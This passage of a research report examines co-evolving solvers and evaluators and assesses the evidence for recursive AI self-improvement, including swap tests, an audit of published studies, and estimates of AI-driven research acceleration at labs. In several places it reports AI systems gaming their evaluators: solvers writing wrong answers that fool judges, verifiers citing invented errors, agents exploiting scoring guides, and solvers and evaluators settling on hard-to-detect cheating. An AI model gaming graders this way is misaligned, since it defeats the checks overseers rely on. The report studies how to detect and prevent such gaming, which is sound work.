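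It is also unclear how much the reviewer contributed. The search replaced its reviewer three times before finding its best coding agent, and the reviewer's anchor score rose each time. Yet every promoted reviewer except the last accepted more than 80% of the code changes that failed DeepSWE's tests, nearly the same share as for changes that passed. The last reviewer accepted only 21% of the failing changes, but it also rejected most of the passing ones, and the search had already found its best agent by then. The reviewer may have helped in another way, since 83% of the accepted code edits changed parts of the program that the coder and reviewer shared, or changed both roles.

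On Polyglot, the co-evolved agent solved 71.7% of 166 held-out tasks and the fixed-evaluator agent solved 69.9%, a difference of three tasks. The co-evolving search used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens to find its agent. A review takes one model call by default, whereas running the tests requires the agent to work through a whole task first. These results are mainly evidence of a faster search, and they again come from one search of each kind.

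### Harder tasks for a robot

Only the reward-design experiment repeated its main comparison, with five searches of each kind. It reused the robot task from HyperAgents, which uses walking during the search and jumping as the final test. In one version, the system made walking harder as the search went on by placing obstacles in the robot's path. All five searches with obstacles produced a jumping robot, compared with three of five without them, and the average score was 0.365 with obstacles and 0.306 without. If obstacles made no difference, two failures among ten searches would both fall in the group without obstacles 22% of the time. The experiment didn't use a learned evaluator, so it tests whether gradually harder tasks help, much as POET did.

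### Papers and proofs

In the final paper-writing test, each writer produced 100 papers from the titles and abstracts of existing papers. Four automated reviewers judged the new papers.

| Reviewer | Writer from fixed-evaluator search | Best co-evolved writer |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana's hand-written prompt | 1% | 5% |
| HyperAgents | 12% | 40% |
| Fixed-evaluator search | 64% | 86% |
| Co-evolving search | 10% | 31% |
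| Average | 21.8% | 40.5% |

The best co-evolved writer took about five times as much search to find, but another from the same run reached 38.8% with about as much search as the fixed-evaluator writer. Two of the reviewers came from the searches under comparison, which could have biased the result, but the two outside reviewers alone would give averages of 6.5% and 22.5%, so the lead does not depend on a reviewer that evolved with the writer.

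It is much less certain that the papers are any better, because no person judged them. The initial writer is a single call to a language model with no tools for running experiments. The search may have made the papers more convincing without improving the science. Agreement among automated reviewers does not rule this out, because Zhou's solver learned to write wrong answers that fooled several models it had never trained against.

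In a control run that never replaced the reviewer, the writer ended with all 75 of its validation papers accepted, so the reviewer's decisions could no longer be used to separate good papers from better ones. However, the most accurate reviewer came from the fixed-evaluator search. It agreed with the human decision on 88% of 100 held-out human papers, compared with 84% for the best co-evolved reviewer and 80% for the one selected with the pool. But it accepted machine-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human ones, whereas the reviewer selected with the pool accepted about 30% of each. Equal rates are only appropriate if the two sets of papers are equally good, which the experiment did not measure.

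In the proof-writing test, each system attempted 20 Olympiad problems, and three automated graders scored every proof from 0 to 7. The best co-evolved prover averaged 4.33, the hand-built system 4.07 and the fixed-evaluator prover 3.73. The standard errors are about 0.4, which is probably too small because they were calculated as if the three grades for each proof were independent. Excluding scores from the grader that evolved alongside the prover, the co-evolved system averages 4.03 and the hand-built one 4.08.

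The graders also disagreed about which proofs were complete. The co-evolved grader gave full marks to 12 of its own system's 20 proofs, while the other two gave full marks to 8 and 9. All three gave full marks to 11 of the hand-built system's proofs. The search therefore roughly matched a system that people designed for Olympiad problems, without using that system's specialized rules, but there is no good evidence that it did better. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), an announcement of the research, calls the work preliminary and says longer searches are needed.

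### Anchors in other systems

In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained one model to write both programs and the tests for them. Each training problem comes with some correct tests for deciding which of the model's programs are right. A generated test that passes all the right programs earns one point for each wrong program it catches. A test that fails any right program loses one point for each wrong program it passes. For example, if the model writes 6 right programs and 10 wrong ones, a test that passes all 6 and catches 7 of the wrong ones earns 7 points, while a test that passes all 16 earns none. If the reward depended only on passing the right programs, the model could earn it with tests that catch nothing.

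Training raised the models' accuracy by 5.3% when they wrote one program, and by 9.0% when they wrote 16 and used 16 of their own tests to choose one. The larger gain includes better selection as well as better programming, because better tests help a model pick out correct programs that it can already write.

*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) used much less outside information. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and alternates between improving a solver's prompt and a grader's prompt. It never sees correct answers while editing the prompts, but it uses a labelled validation set to decide when to stop and which versions to keep. *DUET* also tested the same method with each benchmark's own evaluator in place of the co-evolving grader. The table shows averages over three runs.

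| Benchmark | Before | Co-evolving grader | Benchmark's own evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions | 92.8 | 96.5 | 96.0 |
| Customer service | 80.3 | 89.4 | 86.1 |
| Professional work in Excel | 47.6 | 52.2 | 54.9 |
| Spreadsheet editing | 72.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 |

The co-evolving grader did about as well as the benchmark's own evaluator, which is useful when no such evaluator exists. Gao and colleagues emphasize that their system also beat two methods that had access to the benchmark's evaluator, but those methods edit prompts differently, so co-evolution does not explain the whole lead. The grader's improvement was fragile. On the financial questions, its agreement with the benchmark about which of two answers was better rose from 67.9% to 75.0%, but it fell to 62.7% in a version that took the tasks in a fixed order.

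An anchor can be very small. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evolved a metric from small programs that each detect one kind of fault. It selected metrics for agreement with ten reference examples and tested the result on others that the search had not used. Agents improved 88% to 110% as much under this metric as they did with correct answers or the best available scoring guide. Without the safeguards around the anchor, the metric collapsed into one that detected nothing useful. Even with them, agents learned to exploit the scoring guide for written reports, and detecting this required a separate judge.

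Some systems have no outside standard to check the evaluator against. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* describes a model that writes scoring criteria for each question, which a small frozen judge then applies. The criteria earn a reward if they lead the judge to rank two answers in the expected order, but both answers come from the model being trained. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that without human preference data, rewards generated entirely by the model itself often fail to produce a reliable evaluator. It also warns that a solver and an evaluator can adapt to each other and settle on cheating that is harder to detect.

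Another approach is to keep the evaluator and add rules as new faults appear. In Self-Guided Self-Play, people read the model's output and wrote the rules. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) instead uses a second language model, which looks for suspicious patterns in the answers that training is reinforcing and adds penalties for them.

Anchors also help researchers interpret a change in scores. If an agent's score rises after its evaluator changes, either the agent or the evaluator could be responsible. *Who Drifted* (2026) suggests having the evaluator periodically rescore the same human-labelled examples. Since those examples never change, any shift in their scores must come from the evaluator.

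### Extending the anchor

A fixed anchor keeps an evaluator accurate only on the kinds of work the anchor contains. A solver that moves beyond its starting ability will produce unlabelled work with subtler mistakes. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by producing new labels during training. The researchers first trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1, then trained a proof generator to earn high scores from it. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but citing invented errors. To prevent this, the researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, also on expert scores, to judge whether the errors the verifier reported were real.

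As the generator improved, the system labelled its new proofs by running many independent checks on each one. If the meta-verifier confirmed the errors reported by enough of the checks that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no check found a real error, the proof received a 1. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and the researchers found that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

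Mathematicians then graded the finished proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human scored 90. These grades are much stronger evidence that the proofs are correct than a score from a panel of models. But the system used a lot of computation on each problem, starting with 64 proofs and 64 checks of each, then refining the best for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues did not compare it with a generator trained against a frozen verifier, or with the original model given the same computation, so the results don't show how much the improving verifier contributed or how many of the problems the original model could not have solved.

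## Evidence for recursive self-improvement

Most of the experiments described so far measured whether a solver, a program or an agent got better. Recursive self-improvement also requires the improver that produces these gains to get better. In their October 2026 audit of research on the subject, Chen and colleagues distinguish five claims and the evidence each one needs.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
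|---|---|
| The final system is better than the initial one | A comparison on tasks that played no part in the search, with equal budgets and a grader that doesn't share the search's mistakes |
| Gains accumulate | Scores after successive rounds on a fixed set of such tasks |
| Gains repeat | At least two complete reruns, each tested in this way |
| The improver is better | A swap test |
| Improver gains grow | A series of swap tests over a stated period, with the total cost |

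A loop with a fixed improver can produce a better system and accumulate gains every time it runs. Many useful systems work this way. An improver can also get better while scores level off, for example because the system is already close to the highest possible score.

### The swap test

Suppose a system solves 40% of a set of tasks, and researchers have saved two versions of its improver, one from the start of a run and one from the end. They give each version the same system to improve and the same budget, repeat the experiment four times, and test the resulting systems on new tasks.

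| Improver | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 44% | 47% | 45% | 48% | 46% |
| New | 49% | 53% | 50% | 52% | 51% |

The old improver added 6 points on average and the new one added 11. Both had the same starting system and budget, and the new improver's worst run beat the old one's best, so the 5-point difference is good evidence that the improver got better at improving this system. Repeating the test from other starting systems would show how widely the advantage applies.

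To show that the gains from each new improver grow, the researchers would need at least one more version. If a third improver's successors averaged 56% from the same starting point, each version would have added a steady 5 points to its predecessor's result. If they averaged 60%, the advantage would have grown from 5 points to 9. Even a larger advantage may not be worthwhile if the third improver took ten times as much computation to produce.

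Suppose a paper reports only that one run raised a system's score from 40% to 55%. That result establishes none of the five claims, even though the rise is bigger than either improver achieved in the swap test. If the search chose between versions using the same tasks that produced the reported score, part of the rise may be luck. The final score doesn't show whether the gain built up over many rounds or came from one early change. Another run might end at 43%, and the old improver might also have reached 55% from the same start.

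Zhang and colleagues compared an evolving improver with a frozen one in their work on the Darwin Gödel Machine. This comparison is weaker than a swap test because the two improvers soon have different systems to work on. If the evolving run ended at 55% and the frozen one at 48%, the 7-point difference wouldn't show that the later improver is better. An early change in the evolving run might have repaired a faulty file editor, which would make every later improvement easier to find, and the old improver might have done just as well from that point.

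### Three ways a score can mislead

Chen and colleagues prove three results about what ordinary scores can hide. One concerns selection. Suppose a loop tries N changes that make no real difference, and accepts a change whenever it beats the best score so far. If the random errors in the scores are independent, the loop accepts the i-th change with probability 1/(i + 1), since its score has to be the highest of the i + 1 seen so far. The expected number of accepted changes is

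1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1),

which is about 4.2 for 99 changes. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best score will end up an average of 2.51σ above the initial one.

Choosing the best of many noisy scores can produce a large false gain. If a system solves 40% of tasks and each score comes from a fresh sample of 60 tasks, the scores have a standard deviation of about 6.3 percentage points. After 99 useless changes, its best score would be about 56%, although its average gain on new tasks would be zero. Real loops usually test every version on the same tasks, so the errors are correlated and the false gain is normally smaller, but it still occurs. When Athanor's developers retested 23 of the system's best candidates, 19 did worse on average than they had at first.

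New tasks solve this problem only if the grader is sound. Let b be the amount by which the judge used in the search overrates a system, and let λ be the share of this bias that the final grader has too. Then, on average,

measured gain − true gain = λ × (b at the end − b at the start).

Suppose the judge overrates the initial system by 2 points and the final one by 12. If the final grader shares 60% of that bias, it will overstate the gain by 6 points (60% of the 10-point difference). A judge from another company isn't necessarily safer, since models from other families also accepted the wrong answers in Zhou's experiment. Researchers can estimate the shared fraction, λ, only by comparing the grader with a measure that has unrelated errors, such as software tests or a panel of experts.

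The remaining result shows why ordinary runs can't replace a swap test. Suppose the old improver added 6 points to the original system, and the new improver added 9 to a more advanced one.

| System being improved | Old improver | New improver |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +6 | unknown |
| Later | unknown | +9 |

If a later round produces a larger gain, the new improver may be better, or the later system may be easier to improve. If each state of the system is always paired with the same improver, no number of ordinary runs can show how a different improver would have done on that state. A swap test measures one of these missing combinations by running an improver on a state it would not otherwise work on.

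Starting from two systems with equal scores doesn't solve the problem. Both might score zero, one because it can't do the task and the other because it gives correct answers in the wrong format. Almost any improver would do much better with the system that only needs its format fixed.

### What published studies test

Chen and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for papers that mention recursive self-improvement, or a close variant, in the title or abstract. They found 173 papers posted up to 17 October 2026, including 106 posted since the start of September. In 114 of the 173 papers, the researchers had run and evaluated an improvement loop, and in 90 of those they called their own system recursive self-improvement. The table covers those 90 papers.

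| Evidence reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Some test beyond the development tasks | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Test on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Comparison with another use of the same budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| Independent tests of two or more complete reruns | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Independent tests across rounds, among studies claiming accumulating gains | 27 of 45 (60%) |
| Swap test with matched budgets, among studies claiming a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

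Cost is a less likely explanation for the lack of swap tests, even though reruns that involve training models or running many agents are expensive. This is because 23 of the 26 studies made some comparison involving the improver, and the proposed method came out ahead in 22 of them. Seven compared an evolving improver with a frozen one. Three ran a swap test without stating that the budgets matched. Nine compared something else, such as the frozen and changing evaluators in the Red Queen Gödel Machine.

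The percentages for product testing are probably too favorable. A language model did the first round of coding, and a person then independently coded a random sample of 30 studies. Where the two disagreed, a third reader agreed with the person in 174 of 177 cases. In the corrected sample, 45% of the 22 studies that call their systems recursive self-improvement tested on tasks not used for selection, and 14% tested reruns. The count of four swap tests is more reliable, because a second coder independently checked every improver comparison. But with only 26 studies in the group, the 95% interval for the share with swap tests runs from 6% to 34%.

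The search also missed work that doesn't use the phrase. As a check, Chen and colleagues coded 20 well-known studies that another group had picked as representative, 18 of which the search had not found. Eight of the 20 claimed a better improver, but only one of those eight included a matched swap test. The counts cover only what researchers reported, so a system with no reported swap test might still pass one.

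### The four matched comparisons

STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, is a program that uses a language model to improve programs, including itself. Given the same tasks and initial solutions, the self-improved version did better than the original with GPT-4, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, two weaker models.

MetaRSI provides the clearest numbers. Its developers improved two copies of one system, one with the original improver and the other with an updated version. With equal budgets and test data kept separate from the search, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2.

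Sivia learns drawing skills and also learns how to update them. Its learned updater did better than its initial one when both started from the same skill. In MASS, the model was better at optimizing other agents' workflows after one generation of training than before it. However, the same model acts as agent, evaluator and optimizer in MASS, and one of the two outside judges also generated its practice tasks. The gains appeared in the judges' scores, while results on two benchmarks with automatic tests were flat or slightly lower.

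Three of these comparisons favor the later improver and one is mixed. Of the four, only STOP and MetaRSI have independent tests of complete reruns. They are good evidence that an improver can get better in a narrow setting, but not that such gains keep growing.

Looking only at studies that claim a better improver also leaves out disappointing results. AIDE², a system that improves AI research agents, is not among the 26. Its developers compared two research agents as improvers, one that the system had discovered and one that engineers had built, and gave each three runs from the same starting point. The two groups of runs ended at 0.780 and 0.782, and the developers called the result inconclusive.

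Chen and colleagues also exclude HyperAgents, on the grounds that its transfer experiment transferred the task agent together with the meta agent. This may be too strict, because some runs transferred only the meta agent.

### Competing definitions

Some researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" much more broadly. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines it to include any system that helps to modify itself, keeps the changes and uses the revised version for later tasks and further modifications. An agent that keeps revising its own notes could meet this definition without getting better at revising them.

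In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) say that recursive self-improvement requires improving the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. They place it last in a list of seven milestones, after training better models, evolving harnesses and automating feedback. This requirement is closer to Chen and colleagues' standard, but a system that can edit that mechanism may make it worse, so a swap test is also needed.

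The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) distinguishes between gains on tasks, retained abilities and better update procedures. It concludes that existing systems can, in limited settings, improve how they produce later updates, but that studies have not established that self-improvement reliably accelerates. The four matched comparisons support this conclusion.

A different approach is to test whether AI agents can do the work that improving AI requires. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe 45 research tasks, from choosing training data to designing model architectures. Each task comes with a working baseline and a best possible score, and an agent's result is

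(agent's score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline).

An agent that raises accuracy from 11% to 74% closes 71% of the gap to 100% (63 of 89 points). The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed an average of 29.7% of the gap, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On tasks that involve pre-training, the initial training of a model on large amounts of data, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

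Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. The benchmark shows that agents have a lot of room to improve at AI research, but it doesn't directly test recursion, because an agent could be getting better at improving itself while still weak at research, or might be strong at research and never work on its own successor. Some of the best possible scores may also be unattainable. For example, no language model can predict new text with zero error, so even an excellent result could close only a small part of the gap to a perfect score.

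### Training a model to improve other models

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained a model to be a better improver. Their method, LM2LM, teaches the open model Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to the design and training of other language models. Another model turns each proposal into code, and an experiment then trains the target model from scratch. The gain from a proposal is

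error with the standard recipe − error with the proposed change,

where the error measures how badly the target model predicts text it wasn't trained on.

Reinforcement learning needs feedback on thousands of proposals, and Lin and colleagues estimate that testing 25,600 of them with real experiments could cost over $16 million. They instead used GPT-6 Sol to predict the gains, guided by the results of 100 real experiments. At three points during training, they tested some of the proposals it had rated highest and added the results to its records, bringing the total to 200 experiments.

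Without these updates, the proposer would have learned to exploit mistakes in the predictions. Late in a longer training run, a predictor that kept only its original records ranked pairs of proposals correctly 37% of the time, worse than guessing, compared with 61% for a predictor that received the updates.

Lin and colleagues tested the trained proposer with real experiments on tasks it had not seen. The table shows average gains for autoregressive models, which write text one piece at a time, and for diffusion models, which refine a whole passage over several steps. For the last column, the researchers trained a separate proposer without any data from the Qwen3 family. The two types of model use different units, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

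| Proposer | Autoregressive models | Diffusion models | Qwen3, an unseen family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.9 | −4.2 | 3.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 2.0 | 20.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol with experimental records | 6.2 | 4.9 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after LM2LM | 17.1 | 7.1 | 53.7 |

Before training, 70% of Qwen3.8-27B's proposals for autoregressive models made those models worse, compared with 39% after training. This comparison is close to a swap test because both versions faced the same research situations and made four proposals for each. It is strong evidence that training can make a model better at improving other models, including unfamiliar ones.

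However, the proposals improved other models and never changed Qwen3.8-27B itself, so this is not yet recursive self-improvement. The training also relied on GPT-6 Sol's predictions, and Lin and colleagues tested individual proposals, not complete research projects. To show recursive self-improvement, they would have to use the proposals to build the next proposer, then check whether it made better suggestions than its predecessor.

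### Faster research inside laboratories

AI companies already use their models to help develop the next ones, on a far larger scale than these experiments. The most detailed outside evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

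METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

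Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's progress could look too fast if its older models were better than their scores suggested, or too slow by comparison if other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, or about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase if the rate has risen from 1 to 1.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't fully check these judgments because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

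In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that the company says agents do three days' work for each day its researchers work.

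According to 龙's Chinese news report on the September post, *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, that ratio compares the total running time of agents with human working hours. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds as much to this total as one that makes a discovery. Researchers were also running more experiments, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown too, so the increase can't be credited entirely to agents.

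In November, OpenAI published a broader set of measures in a second post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). They cover how much researchers use agents, how they spend their time, how much code they change and how many experiments they run. The post also includes the OpenAI ECI, which, judging by its name, appears to be a company version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index can show that models are improving faster but not why, because more computation, better data or new ideas from staff could all raise it.

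### People in the loop

At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up only a small share of agents' output. The improvements come from a company of researchers and engineers using AI tools. If better tools speed up that company's work, AI is contributing to its own development, but this doesn't show that an AI system could sustain the process without people.

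The work people still do can also limit the speedup. Suppose agents do 80% of research work ten times faster, while people do the other 20% at the old pace. The whole process then takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, which makes it about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents could not make it more than five times faster. OpenAI expects that overall progress probably won't keep up with its measures of code and experiments. However, according to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

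Faster progress also does not necessarily compound. If Anthropic keeps improving its models at twice the old rate, it will make two years of progress every year, but the rate will stay constant. The gains compound only if each new generation of models raises the rate again. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if the acceleration does compound, a simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. METR's estimate of the current rate does not show that the acceleration is compounding.

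Cotra also argues that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold, "dramatic acceleration", is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic has said only that it may soon meet this threshold. The definition suits a safety policy because progress at that speed could create risks even with people in the loop. But a company could meet it without a closed loop, and a small experiment could have a closed loop while barely affecting the pace of research.

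A laboratory could get closer to a swap test by giving two similar teams the same starting model, code and computing budget. One team would use last year's agents and the other current ones. Comparing the models they produced would show how much the newer agents had improved the combined team of people and AI. To test a closed loop, the laboratory would have to repeat the comparison with the agents making the research decisions themselves.
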